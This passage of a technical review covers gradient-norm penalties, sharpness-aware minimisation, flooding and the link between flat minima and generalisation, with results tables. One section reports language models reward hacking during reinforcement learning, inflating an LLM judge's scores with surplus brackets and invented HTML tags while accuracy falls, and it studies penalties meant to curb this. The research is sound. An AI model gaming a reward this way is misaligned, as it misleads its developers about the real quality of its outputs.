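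How much this helps depends on the target, and the sparse target was the favourable case. The effect is also gradual. Woodworth and colleagues show that the initial scale may have to be exponentially small before the solution's L1 norm is close to the minimum. In the two-feature example, lowering s from 0.1 to 0.09 reduces β₁ only from 0.097 to 0.087.

Classification networks usually train on a logistic or cross-entropy loss, which has no finite minimum when the network can separate the classes perfectly. The theorem's first assumption then fails. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied SAM on diagonal networks with logistic loss. For a single example with feature values 1 and 2, gradient descent ends up relying on the larger feature. SAM also ends up relying on the larger feature if its loss converges to zero, but its predictor relies on the smaller one first. In some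 runs with ρ = 1, the predictor shrank to zero or aligned with the smaller feature. Moon and colleagues attribute the early preference to SAM's division by the gradient norm, which the squared penalty lacks. The forward step's advantage in sparse regression therefore may not extend to classifiers.

### ReLU, GELU and second derivatives

The accuracy of a penalty computed by double backpropagation also depends on the activation function. Dauphin and colleagues explain this with the two-part split of the Hessian from the earlier discussion of saddles. If z is the vector of network outputs and J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, the split is

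H = JᵀH_zJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ)∇²zₖ,

where H_z holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term is the Gauss–Newton part. In the second, most terms of ∇²zₖ include the second derivative of the activation function.

Two popular activation functions, ReLU and GELU, have very different second derivatives. ReLU is max(0, x), two straight lines that meet at a kink at zero. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and software uses zero. GELU is a smooth function of similar shape, xΦ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its second derivative is defined everywhere and is clearly nonzero around x = 0.

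Dauphin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with either ReLU or GELU activations. Without a penalty, both reached 76.8% test accuracy. The researchers then added the unsquared penalty λ‖∇L‖, differentiated exactly. As λ rose to 0.1, the GELU networks became more accurate and the ReLU networks less accurate. A wide residual network on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

GELU and ReLU differ in more than their second derivatives, so comparing them doesn't by itself identify the cause. A follow-up experiment used the family xΦ(kx), which is GELU at k = 1 and approaches ReLU as k grows. As k grows, the second derivative becomes a spike about 1/k wide with a height proportional to k. Few units then have inputs close enough to zero to contribute, but each of those contributes a lot, which makes the Hessian-gradient product noisy. Accuracy fell as k increased with λ = 0.1, but k made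 no difference without the penalty.

The most direct test changed only the second derivative. Automatic differentiation software lets the user replace a function's derivative with another formula. Dauphin and colleagues used a smooth bump instead of zero as ReLU's second derivative, and set GELU's second derivative to zero. Neither change affects the network's outputs or its ordinary gradient, so training without a penalty would be identical. With the penalty, the modified ReLU nearly matched unmodified GELU, while the modified GELU did about as badly as plain ReLU. This is strong evidence that the missing second derivatives cause the problem. For ReLU, a deliberately wrong penalty gradient worked better than the one the software normally computes.

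A finite step can pick up the kinks that pointwise derivatives miss. Consider L = ½(max(0, θ) − 1)² at θ = 0.02. The gradient is −0.98 and the curvature is 1, so double backpropagation gives H∇L = −0.98. A forward step with ε = 0.1 goes to θ = −0.078, on the other side of the kink, where the gradient is zero. The finite-difference estimate is therefore (0 + 0.98)/0.1 = 9.8, which is ten times larger and has the opposite sign. It reflects the fact that the squared gradient drops from almost 1 to 0 across the kink. (In this tiny example crossing would be a mistake, since the unit would shut off and never fit its target. Whether such information helps a real network is a matter for experiment.)

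SAM gets its curvature information from a finite step, and Dauphin and colleagues found that it worked about equally well with ReLU and GELU. The exact penalty behaved much like SAM with GELU, but the two diverged with ReLU as the coefficient grew.

This probably explains part of the gap between forward differences and double backpropagation on CIFAR, since the networks there used ReLU. It does not explain why forward differences beat backward differences, which also cross kinks. The theory of diagonal networks is the better candidate for explaining that result.

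The second part of the Hessian, which contains the network's second derivatives, seems to be useful in the update but harmful when penalised directly. Dauphin and colleagues also penalised the trace of the whole Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and found little benefit. Penalising only the trace of the Gauss–Newton part improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. That trace is the average squared gradient norm when the labels are drawn from the network's predictions, so penalising it is close to using a per-example gradient penalty. The network's second derivatives still enter the update through the gradient of this penalty.

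### SAM and the mixing coefficient

The link between finite-difference penalties and SAM is an algebraic identity. Write g for the gradient at θ and g′ for the gradient at the uphill point θ + εg. The finite-difference update follows the direction

g + 2μ(g′ − g)/ε = (1 − 2μ/ε)g + (2μ/ε)g′.

The update is a weighted mix of the two gradients. When 2μ = ε, the first term disappears and the update uses only g′, which makes it SAM without normalisation. This equivalence holds for any loss and any step size. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the best settings lay on or close to the line 2μ = ε, but in the diagonal networks they did not.

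Zhao and colleagues derived the same kind of mix for the unsquared penalty λ‖∇L‖. Their uphill step has a fixed length ρ in the direction of the gradient, and the update direction is

(1 − α)g + αg′, with α = λ/ρ.

SAM in its usual, normalised form is the case α = 1, so its penalty coefficient λ always equals its step length ρ. Separating them makes sense because ρ sets the distance over which the update averages the Hessian, while λ sets the weight of that average. For example, ρ = 0.1 with α = 0.5 has the same λ as ρ = 0.05 with α = 1, but averages over twice the distance. Zhao and colleagues report lower test error with a tuned α than with SAM.

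SAM was designed for a different goal, which was to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the parameters θ. It approximates the highest point by a single uphill step, and its gradient calculation ignores the fact that the uphill point moves when θ does. For the normalised step, ignoring this movement makes no difference to first order in ρ, because the loss at the uphill point is about L + ρ‖∇L‖, whose gradient is g + ρHg/‖g‖, and g′ has the same expansion.

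For the unnormalised step, the penalty coefficient depends on whether we expand the objective or the update. Let g be the gradient of the loss L at θ, H the Hessian there, and g′ the gradient at θ + ρg. The loss at θ + ρg is about L + ρ‖∇L‖², but g′ is about g + ρHg, which is the gradient of L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖². An appendix by Dauphin and colleagues gives the coefficient as ρ because it expands the objective.

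First-order agreement does not determine what SAM does near a minimum, where the gradient is small and higher-order terms matter. Wen (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, proves that each of SAM's two approximations alone leads to a wrong local conclusion about the kind of sharpness SAM reduces, but that together they give the right one for full-batch gradients. This happens because SAM aligns the gradient with the Hessian's direction of greatest curvature.

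### Flooding

Flooding also contains a finite-difference penalty, though it was not designed to include one. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method to keep the training loss L from falling to zero. The user picks a flood level b and trains on |L − b| + b. This is ordinary gradient descent while L is above b, but the gradient changes sign when L falls below b, so training then raises the loss. The loss ends up hovering around b, and Ishida and colleagues expected the parameters to perform a "random walk" that drifts into flat regions.

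Suppose that the loss starts below b and one uphill step takes it above b. The next step goes down:

1. θ₁ = θ₀ + η∇L(θ₀)
2. θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L(θ₁)

Adding the two gives

θ₂ = θ₀ − η[∇L(θ₀ + η∇L(θ₀)) − ∇L(θ₀)],

which is θ₀ minus η² times the forward-difference estimate of H∇L with ε = η. Karakida and colleagues point out that this is the update for the penalty alone, with μ = η/2 and learning rate η. If the loss starts above b and the downhill step comes first, the result is a backward difference. On L = θ⁴/4 with θ₀ = 1, η = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the parameter goes up to 1.1 and back down to 0.9669. The net move is −0.0331, or −0.01 × 3.31.

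The implicit penalty from the theory of finite steps explains the same result. A downhill step follows the flow of L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². An uphill step is gradient descent on −L, so it follows the flow of −L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². Over the pair of steps, L and −L cancel and the penalty remains. Ordinary training also has this term, but the loss gradient is usually much larger and obscures its effect.

The argument applies only while descent and ascent steps alternate. In the one-parameter example, the third ascent step leaves the loss below the flood level b, so another ascent step follows and undoes the progress. A network can move in many directions while its loss stays near b, so its gradient norm can keep falling. When Karakida and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with b = 0.05, the loss reached the flood level at around the tenth epoch, and the gradient norm then began to decrease. Runs with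 larger initial learning rates ended with smaller gradient norms, as expected if μ grows with η.

The identity is exact for full-batch steps, but flooding normally uses minibatches. The uphill and downhill steps then use different data, so their loss gradients no longer cancel. This leaves a random move of order η, which is larger than the penalty's contribution of order η². The sign of each step also depends on the current minibatch's loss, so steps on easy minibatches go uphill more often than steps on hard ones. In practice, training can therefore involve both a random walk and the gradient penalty.

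### Minibatch noise and newer accounts of SAM

Recent theory qualifies the idea that SAM works because it penalises the gradient norm. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, approximate unnormalised minibatch SAM by a gradient flow with random noise. To leading order, the loss that drives the flow is

L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2B)Γ,

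with Γ, as before, the variance of the per-example gradients. This is the minibatch version of the penalty, again with μ = ρ/2. If SAM computes its uphill step from the full-batch gradient instead, the term in Γ disappears. SAM of that kind improves test accuracy little or not at all, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the variance term.

If each minibatch is split into groups of m examples, each with its own uphill step, m replaces B in the last term. With ‖∇L‖² = 1 and Γ = 1,000, the variance contributes about 7.8 times as much as the full-batch norm at B = 128, and 62.5 times as much with groups of 16. In practice, networks trained with smaller groups generalise better. SAM also escaped a deliberately poor minimum faster with smaller groups. The same pattern appeared when Novack and colleagues penalised the gradients of groups within a large batch.

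For normalised SAM, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derived a more complicated effective loss, L plus ρ times the average norm of the minibatch gradient. That average lies between ‖∇L‖ and √(‖∇L‖² + Γ/B), so smaller minibatches generally strengthen this penalty too.

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) examined which part of the Hessian the penalty acts through by measuring the contributions of its two parts to H∇L during training. In image networks, the two contributions were of similar size for most of training. In language models, the Gauss–Newton contribution dominated after the first few steps, and the two contributions often pointed in opposing directions.

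A network can shrink the Gauss–Newton part by becoming overconfident. For two classes, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, whether or not the prediction is right. Measured sharpness then drops even though the network's function is no smoother. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues evaluate only the network's derivatives J at the uphill point and keep the original point's value for the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. This variant beat both SAM and the standard optimiser AdamW on language modelling at an equal number of steps, though each of its steps takes about twice the computation of an AdamW step.

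*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) goes further and treats the gradient-norm term as a defect. It uses an uphill step, such as σ∇L/‖∇L‖², that raises the loss by a fixed amount σ to first order. This makes the gradient-norm term constant and leaves only the curvature term in the objective. However, if the algorithm then simply applies the gradient from the uphill point, as SAM does, the update changes by σH∇L/‖∇L‖² to first order. This is the gradient of σ ln‖∇L‖, so the update would still penalise the gradient norm.

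The size of the uphill step also affects stability. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) finds that larger steps strengthen the bias towards flat minima, as long as the steps remain useful. This agrees with the stability limit for the penalised loss, which falls as μ rises.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, return to the mix of g and g′ with a geometric argument. On a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction, g′ points more towards the sharp directions than g does. For example, with curvatures of 10 and 1, g = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, g′ is (2, 1.1). They prove that, unless g and g′ are parallel, moving far enough along g′ leads to a higher loss than moving the same distance along g. Stepping against g′ therefore moves more directly away from the worst nearby point. Some other mix of the two gradients points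 towards still higher loss, so α = 1 need not be the best choice. Their method occasionally estimates the best mix during training by measuring the loss in several directions, which adds a few per cent to training time.

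## Test accuracy with an explicit penalty, and cases where it does harm

The usual argument for the explicit penalty is that it lowers gradient norms during training, that lower gradient norms lead to flatter minima, and that flatter minima generalise better. Barrett and Dherin state all three claims as predictions about the implicit penalty. The second claim holds only under certain conditions, because the penalty is zero at every minimum and so can favour flat minima only by changing the path training takes or by lowering the stability limit. For the third claim, Barrett and Dherin rely on earlier observations that flat minima tend to coincide with high test accuracy.

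### Whether flat minima generalise better

The intuition behind the third premise is that the loss on new data has nearly the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss of a network at the bottom of a valley with curvature 2, and 0.5 if the curvature is 100.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the best-known objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Scaling a ReLU unit's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so multiplying a layer's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. It does change the curvature. In the model abx, moving from a = b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1 multiplies the sharpness of a perfect fit by about 50. If the fit is imperfect, the squared gradient norm grows by the same factor. Every flat minimum of a ReLU network therefore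 has sharp copies that generalise equally well, so sharpness alone can't determine test accuracy.

One reply to the rescaling objection is that training rarely finds the rescaled copies. Gradient flow on abx leaves a² − b² unchanged, so a run that starts with balanced weights never reaches the extreme copies. Flatness could still predict accuracy among the minima that training reaches. Another reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling can't alter. Adaptive sharpness does this by scaling the change to each weight in proportion to the weight's size. In abx, the curvature in the direction of a is b²x², and multiplying it by a² gives (abx)², which is the same for all copies.

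Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings to test how well over 40 measures predict generalisation. Measures based on sharpness were among the best predictors. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked for measures that predict well under every change of settings, not only on average, and found none.

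Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, focused on transformers and adaptive sharpness. They found that adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped accuracy in some set-ups and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data. The third premise therefore holds for some families of networks but not others.

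The gradient norm can mislead in a similar way. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, shows a language model with 120 million parameters whose gradient norm more than doubles towards the end of training. He traces the rise to weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. The argument is simple for SGD on weights followed by normalisation, where the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. A step adds η²‖∇L‖² to ‖θ‖², and weight decay with coefficient δ removes about 2ηδ‖θ‖². These balance when

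‖∇L‖/‖θ‖ = √(2δ/η),

so cutting the learning rate to a quarter doubles the ratio. A rising gradient norm at the end of a run therefore need not mean that training has moved to a sharper region. Defazio's correction to weight decay removed the rise and also lowered the loss throughout training.

### Results on image classification

Since the third premise is unreliable, we have to judge the penalty by the test accuracy it produces. Even a clear gain would not show that flatness caused it, because the penalty has other effects, such as the bias towards sparse solutions in diagonal networks.

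Barrett and Dherin report that the explicit penalty raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 percentage points. They present this as a control for their work on the implicit penalty, whose role in ordinary training would have been in doubt if adding the term deliberately had not helped. They show the result only as a plot, and don't give the unpenalised network's accuracy or the value of μ in the text or appendix. The baseline must have been below 88%, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. VGG-16, an older design, reaches 94.3% with batch normalisation and standard training in the experiments described next. The appendix lists learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2 for the ResNet-18 runs, but not which one the comparison used. A low rate would have left the baseline with little implicit regularisation and more room to improve. The gain is evidence that the penalty can improve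 a weak training set-up, but little evidence about its effect on a well-tuned one.

Zhao and colleagues compared the unsquared penalty with stronger baselines in 2022. Their test error rates, in per cent, include:

| Network and data | Standard | SAM | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 5.74 | 5.24 | 4.88 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.53 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
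| WideResNet with Shake-Shake, CIFAR-10 | 2.82 | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.99 | 16.53 | 16.02 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64 | 23.16 | 22.87 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97 | 21.02 | 20.53 |

The CIFAR rows use basic augmentation (random crops and flips), and Shake-Shake adds further randomness inside the network. Most of the improvement comes from SAM, the case with mixing coefficient α = 1. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, SAM lowers the error by 0.75 points, and tuning α lowers it by another 0.26.

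That further gain came from an extra round of tuning. For the CIFAR networks, Zhao and colleagues first chose the best of five uphill step lengths for SAM, then kept it and tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. They describe no separate validation set, so they apparently used the test images both to choose α and to measure the result. Noise alone makes the best of nine equally good settings look about 1.5 standard errors better than their average. With five runs per setting, that is about 0.06 points for WideResNet-28-10, well below the gain of 0.26. For the Shake-Shake network, it is about 0.09 points, as large as the gain over SAM.

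On ImageNet they tried only two values of α, 0.7 and 0.8, so selecting the better one affects the result less. The advantage over SAM was 0.3 to 0.5 points, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.17 across three runs. All the networks trained for 100 epochs, but each step with SAM or the penalty needs two gradients. Standard training therefore used about half as much computation, and the table doesn't show what it would have achieved with more epochs.

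Without batch normalisation, VGG-16 often failed to train at larger learning rates, especially with SAM. On CIFAR-10 with cutout, which masks a random square of each image, SAM failed at every step length until the researchers lowered the learning rate. This is consistent with a stronger penalty lowering the stability limit. At the lower learning rate, SAM's error was 6.17%, against 5.31% for standard training. With a smaller α, the network trained at the original learning rate and reached 5.19%. On CIFAR-100 with cutout, standard training was slightly better than both SAM and a smaller α.

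### Penalties that are too strong

WideResNet-28-10 had the lowest error with α of about 0.7 or 0.8 and uphill steps of length 0.05 or 0.1. At α = 0.8, these step lengths give the unsquared norm a coefficient of 0.04 or 0.08. That corresponds to a μ of 0.02 to 0.04 where the gradient norm is 1, and 0.2 to 0.4 where it is 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues also tried α from 1.1 to 2. At α = 2, the gradient norm fell almost to zero right after training began. At the smaller values, it held steady for a time and then collapsed within a few epochs, and the test error began to rise as soon as the norm collapsed. The final error rates differed between runs even though all the gradient norms were close to zero.

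These runs satisfy the first premise perfectly, yet their accuracy is poor. They probably stalled at saddles or other places where the gradient is small but the training loss is still high. The unsquared penalty makes stalling easier because its equivalent μ grows as the gradient shrinks, so even slight negative curvature can eventually attract the parameters. The published curves show gradient norm and test error but not training loss, which would show whether this happened.

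A negative α rewards a large gradient instead of penalising it, and none of the runs with a negative α converged. This shows only that rewarding a large gradient is harmful, although Zhao and colleagues take it as support for the penalty.

In ReLU networks, an exactly differentiated penalty can also lower accuracy because the software treats the activation's second derivative as zero.

### Adaptive optimisers and learning-rate warmup

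Transformers usually train with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the root mean square of its recent gradients. Early in training, this average is unreliable because it is computed from few gradients. Practitioners therefore use learning-rate warmup, starting with a very small learning rate and steadily raising it over the first epochs. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024) found in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?* that the gradient-norm penalty can undo part of warmup's benefit.

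In one set of experiments, vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were trained from scratch on CIFAR. For the largest, ViT-B, trained using Adam without warmup, the penalty lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 18.72% to 16.11%. With warmup, the penalty raised the error from 10.83% to 12.36%.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty also lowered the test accuracy of four versions of CaiT, another transformer design, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but it helped all three versions of a third design, Swin. On CIFAR-100, it improved most networks and made none clearly worse.

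Zhao and colleagues explain the harm through the noise in Adam's step sizes. In the cases where the penalty did harm, the gradient norm was already falling early in training, and the penalty made it fall faster. They model a parameter's gradients as independent random numbers with mean zero, whose variance starts at s and shrinks by a factor q at each step. After t steps, the variance of the adaptive factor that multiplies the learning rate is approximately

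(t/2s) · (1 + qᵗ)(1 − q)² / [(1 + q)(1 − qᵗ)²].

With s = 1 and t = 100, this is 0.005 if the gradients keep their size and 0.062 if their variance shrinks by about 5% per step (q = e^(−0.05)). They conclude that the penalty makes the step sizes more erratic during warmup, which is supposed to stabilise them.

Much of this twelvefold increase is a change of scale. As the gradients shrink, the average adaptive factor rises from about 1 to 2.2, which alone multiplies the variance by 4.9. Relative to the average factor, the variance grows about 2.5 times. RMSProp divides by the same kind of average, yet with warmup the penalty helped or made no difference in all six RMSProp comparisons. The calculation may describe part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the penalty did harm with Adam and not with RMSProp.

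The three remedies all weaken the penalty during warmup. With r as the length of the uphill step and λ as the coefficient of the unsquared norm, the results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 were:

| Penalty during learning-rate warmup | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| None at any time in training | 10.83 |
| Full strength from the start | 12.36 |
| λ and r both rise from zero | 10.22 |
| λ rises from zero, r stays fixed | 9.98 |
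| None until warmup ends, then full strength | 9.42 |

Fixing r avoids the loss of precision that comes with very short uphill steps. Leaving out the penalty during warmup works best here, and it also avoids computing the second gradient on the warmup steps.

The paper's headline gain of up to 3% is the drop from 12.36% to 9.42%, which is measured against the harmful version of the penalty. The gain over no penalty is 1.4 points. Delaying the penalty also helped the smallest Swin network on ImageNet, where the ordinary penalty did no harm. The error there was 23.43% without a penalty, 22.34% with the full penalty from the start and 21.58% with the delayed penalty.

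The success of the remedies doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism. Early training is also when the loss is high and negative curvature is most common, so delaying the penalty would also help if those conditions caused the harm. The experiments also don't show whether the squared penalty would do the same damage. The paper treats the squared and unsquared penalties as equivalent, but only the unsquared one becomes relatively stronger as the gradient falls.

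### Reward hacking in language models

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model so its replies earn higher scores. The scores usually come from a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want, such as a second model trained on human preferences. In reward hacking, the language model exploits flaws in the proxy, so its scores rise while the quality of its replies falls. The usual defence is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's. This penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

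Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing it with a gradient-norm penalty. They argue that this penalty leads to flat maxima of the reward, where small changes to a reply rarely change the proxy reward much. They assume that the true reward also changes gradually between similar replies, so if the proxy gives two nearly identical replies very different scores, at least one score must be wrong.

They turn the last step into a bound. Suppose a fraction P of reply pairs lie within a distance d of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K, while their true rewards differ by at most Cd, which is less than K. The proxy's error in predicting preferences, measured by the log loss, then exceeds the best possible value by at least

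2[σ(K) − σ(Cd)]² · P, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With K = 3, Cd = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.022. The bound shows that sharp differences imply an inaccurate proxy, but not that a flat proxy is accurate. A proxy that gives the same high score to a region of bad replies would satisfy the flatness condition. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their proof assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, whereas text is discrete. For the first step they rely partly on the Lipschitz argument, which fails at the maximum.

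The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the instruction-following task, GPT-4.1-Nano labelled the preferences used to train the reward model, and later judged how often the trained model's replies beat reference replies. In the GSM8K task, made up of school mathematics problems, the reward came either from fixed rules or from a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored each reply. The first three rows below give win rates and the others give accuracy, all in per cent:

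| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
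| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, but only 1.9% after training against the judge with no penalty. In a similar run with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell, as the model learned to get undeserved credit by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm increased as this reward hacking began.

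The comparison with the KL penalty is fairest for instruction following, where the researchers tuned the strength of both penalties. They repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. They tuned neither strength for the mathematics tasks. They tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty and for training without a penalty, but report only the lower one for the KL penalty. With fixed rules and the smallest model, the KL penalty did worse than no penalty, so a weaker KL penalty might have narrowed the gap. The 17-point advantage with a model as judge is harder to dismiss, and it held on average over three runs.

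The penalty also adds little computing time in this setting. In one of their experiments, generating the replies took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.06 seconds without the penalty and 0.15 with it. They reuse the same replies for both gradients, which avoids a second round of generation.

Their pseudocode implies μ = γ/2, where γ is their coefficient, although their formulas imply other values. In the mathematics experiments, γ and the finite-difference step ε are both 0.001. Under the pseudocode, μ is then 0.0005 and the update is identical to SAM without normalisation, apart from clipping.

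A separate test was less favourable. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompts, then measured the true reward on versions without it. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.19 with no added method, 0.39 with the gradient penalty and 0.44 with SAM. After two passes, it was zero in all three.

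Deng and colleagues kept the true reward above 0.5 with their method, which restricts updates to directions learned from a short period of training on clean data. The other methods had no such data. The study is preliminary and doesn't give the strength of the gradient penalty, so a better setting might have delayed the hacking longer. Still, a loophole that works reliably could be the kind of flat but incorrect maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warn about.

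### Related uses in 2026

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) aims to reduce reward hacking in image generators by flattening the reward function, using small changes to both its inputs and its parameters. Its evaluation relies mainly on other proxy rewards, with a limited human study. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) uses the gradient norm as a training signal for language models, instead of checking their answers externally. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave an average mathematics score of 69.8%, against 68.0% for a reward based on the model's confidence with the same normalisation. This result is not evidence for penalising the gradient norm, because the method uses it to score answers.

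The benefit of seeking flatness during pretraining may appear only after pretraining ends. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models pretrained with SAM lost less of their earlier ability when fine-tuned on new data or compressed to lower numerical precision. SAM did not always improve the pretraining loss. Larger peak learning rates and a shorter final phase of learning-rate decay had similar benefits, without the second gradient computation that SAM needs.

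## Can an explicit penalty replace large steps and small batches?

Large learning rates and small batches often give higher test accuracy, and backward error analysis shows that both strengthen the implicit penalty. To test whether the penalty explains the accuracy, researchers train with small steps or large batches, which weakens the implicit penalty and usually lowers test accuracy somewhat. They then add an explicit penalty, μ times a squared gradient norm, to the loss and check whether the accuracy recovers.

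The theory also predicts how strong the explicit penalty should be (μ should be a quarter of the reduction in the learning rate) and which gradients it should use. The choice of gradients matters more when the penalty is meant to imitate small batches. In the earlier example with ‖∇L‖² = 1 and a gradient variance Γ of 1,000, the expected squared norm of a minibatch gradient is 8.8 for batches of 128 and 1.2 for batches of 5,120. This difference comes entirely from the variance, so the explicit penalty has to be applied to the gradient norms of small groups of examples.

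### Replacing large learning rates

Smith and colleagues tested whether a penalty could replace a large learning rate by training a small wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They used minibatches of 32 for 6,400 epochs, or about 10 million steps, and left out momentum and learning-rate decay to stay close to their theory. Without a penalty, test accuracy peaked at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016). They then fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) and varied their penalty's coefficient λ, which equals 4μ. As λ increased, accuracy again rose and then fell, peaking at λ = 2⁻⁶, or μ = 2⁻⁸.

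The best explicit coefficient therefore equalled the best learning rate. The theory predicts a coefficient one-eighth lower, as calculated earlier, but the reported values are all powers of two, which are too widely spaced to show the difference.

The penalty also removed a conflict between fitting the training data and generalising. Without it, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶ and training accuracy at 2⁻¹⁰, a 16-fold difference. (An appendix gives 2⁻⁹ for training accuracy, which would make the difference 8-fold.) With λ = 2⁻⁶, a learning rate of 2⁻⁸ was best for both. Large coefficients and large learning rates also ended with similar training losses, so the penalty had the drawback of large steps as well as their benefit.

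A further experiment fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹ and varied the batch size B and the penalty coefficient λ together. Different batch sizes reached similar test accuracy when λ/B was the same. This parallels the linear scaling rule for η/B, and it would be expected if most of the penalty's effect came from the variance term, whose coefficient is close to μ/B.

The match was looser on Fashion-MNIST, for a wide fully connected network trained for 400 epochs. The best λ was 2⁻², eight times the best learning rate of 2⁻⁵. At λ = 2⁻⁴ the penalised network did about as well as the best unpenalised one, and stronger penalties did better. Instability may explain why the learning rate could not be raised as far. In full-batch training, a learning rate of 2⁻² is stable only where the sharpness is below 8, whereas a penalty with λ = 2⁻² and a learning rate of 2⁻⁹ is stable up to a sharpness of about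 87.

The stability limit also complicates the CIFAR-10 result. For full-batch steps, the limit is 1,024 at a learning rate of 2⁻⁹ and 128 at 2⁻⁶. Adding the penalty with μ = 2⁻⁸ at the smaller rate lowers the limit to about 304. The explicit penalty therefore partly reproduces this second effect of large steps, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Smith and colleagues took each run's highest test accuracy at any point in training, then averaged the best five of seven runs. They did this for both penalised and unpenalised training, so it should not affect the comparison much. They also warn that runs with small learning rates may not have converged, even after 6,400 epochs.

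### Removing minibatches altogether

Geiping and colleagues tried to match SGD with full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise at all. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128, momentum, weight decay, and random crops and flips. They changed the full-batch training in stages. In the table, "blocks" are the fixed groups of images whose gradients they penalised:

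| Training | Peak learning rate | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 300 epochs | 0.1 | 95.70 |
| Full-batch, 300 epochs | 0.1 | 75.42 |
| Full-batch, 3,000 epochs | 0.4 | 87.36 |
| With gradient clipping | 0.4 | 93.85 |
| With clipping and penalty, blocks of 128 | 0.4 | 94.70 |
| With clipping and penalty, blocks of 32 | 0.4 | 94.97 |
| With clipping only | 0.8 | 93.75 |
| With clipping and penalty, blocks of 128 | 0.8 | 95.54 |
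| With clipping and penalty, blocks of 32 | 0.8 | 95.68 |

Full-batch descent takes one step per epoch, so the 300-epoch run took 300 steps, against 117,000 for SGD. Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 points of the initial 20.3-point gap before Geiping and colleagues added any penalty. By then the training loss was similar to that of SGD, so the remaining 1.85 points are a better measure of what small batches contribute to generalisation.

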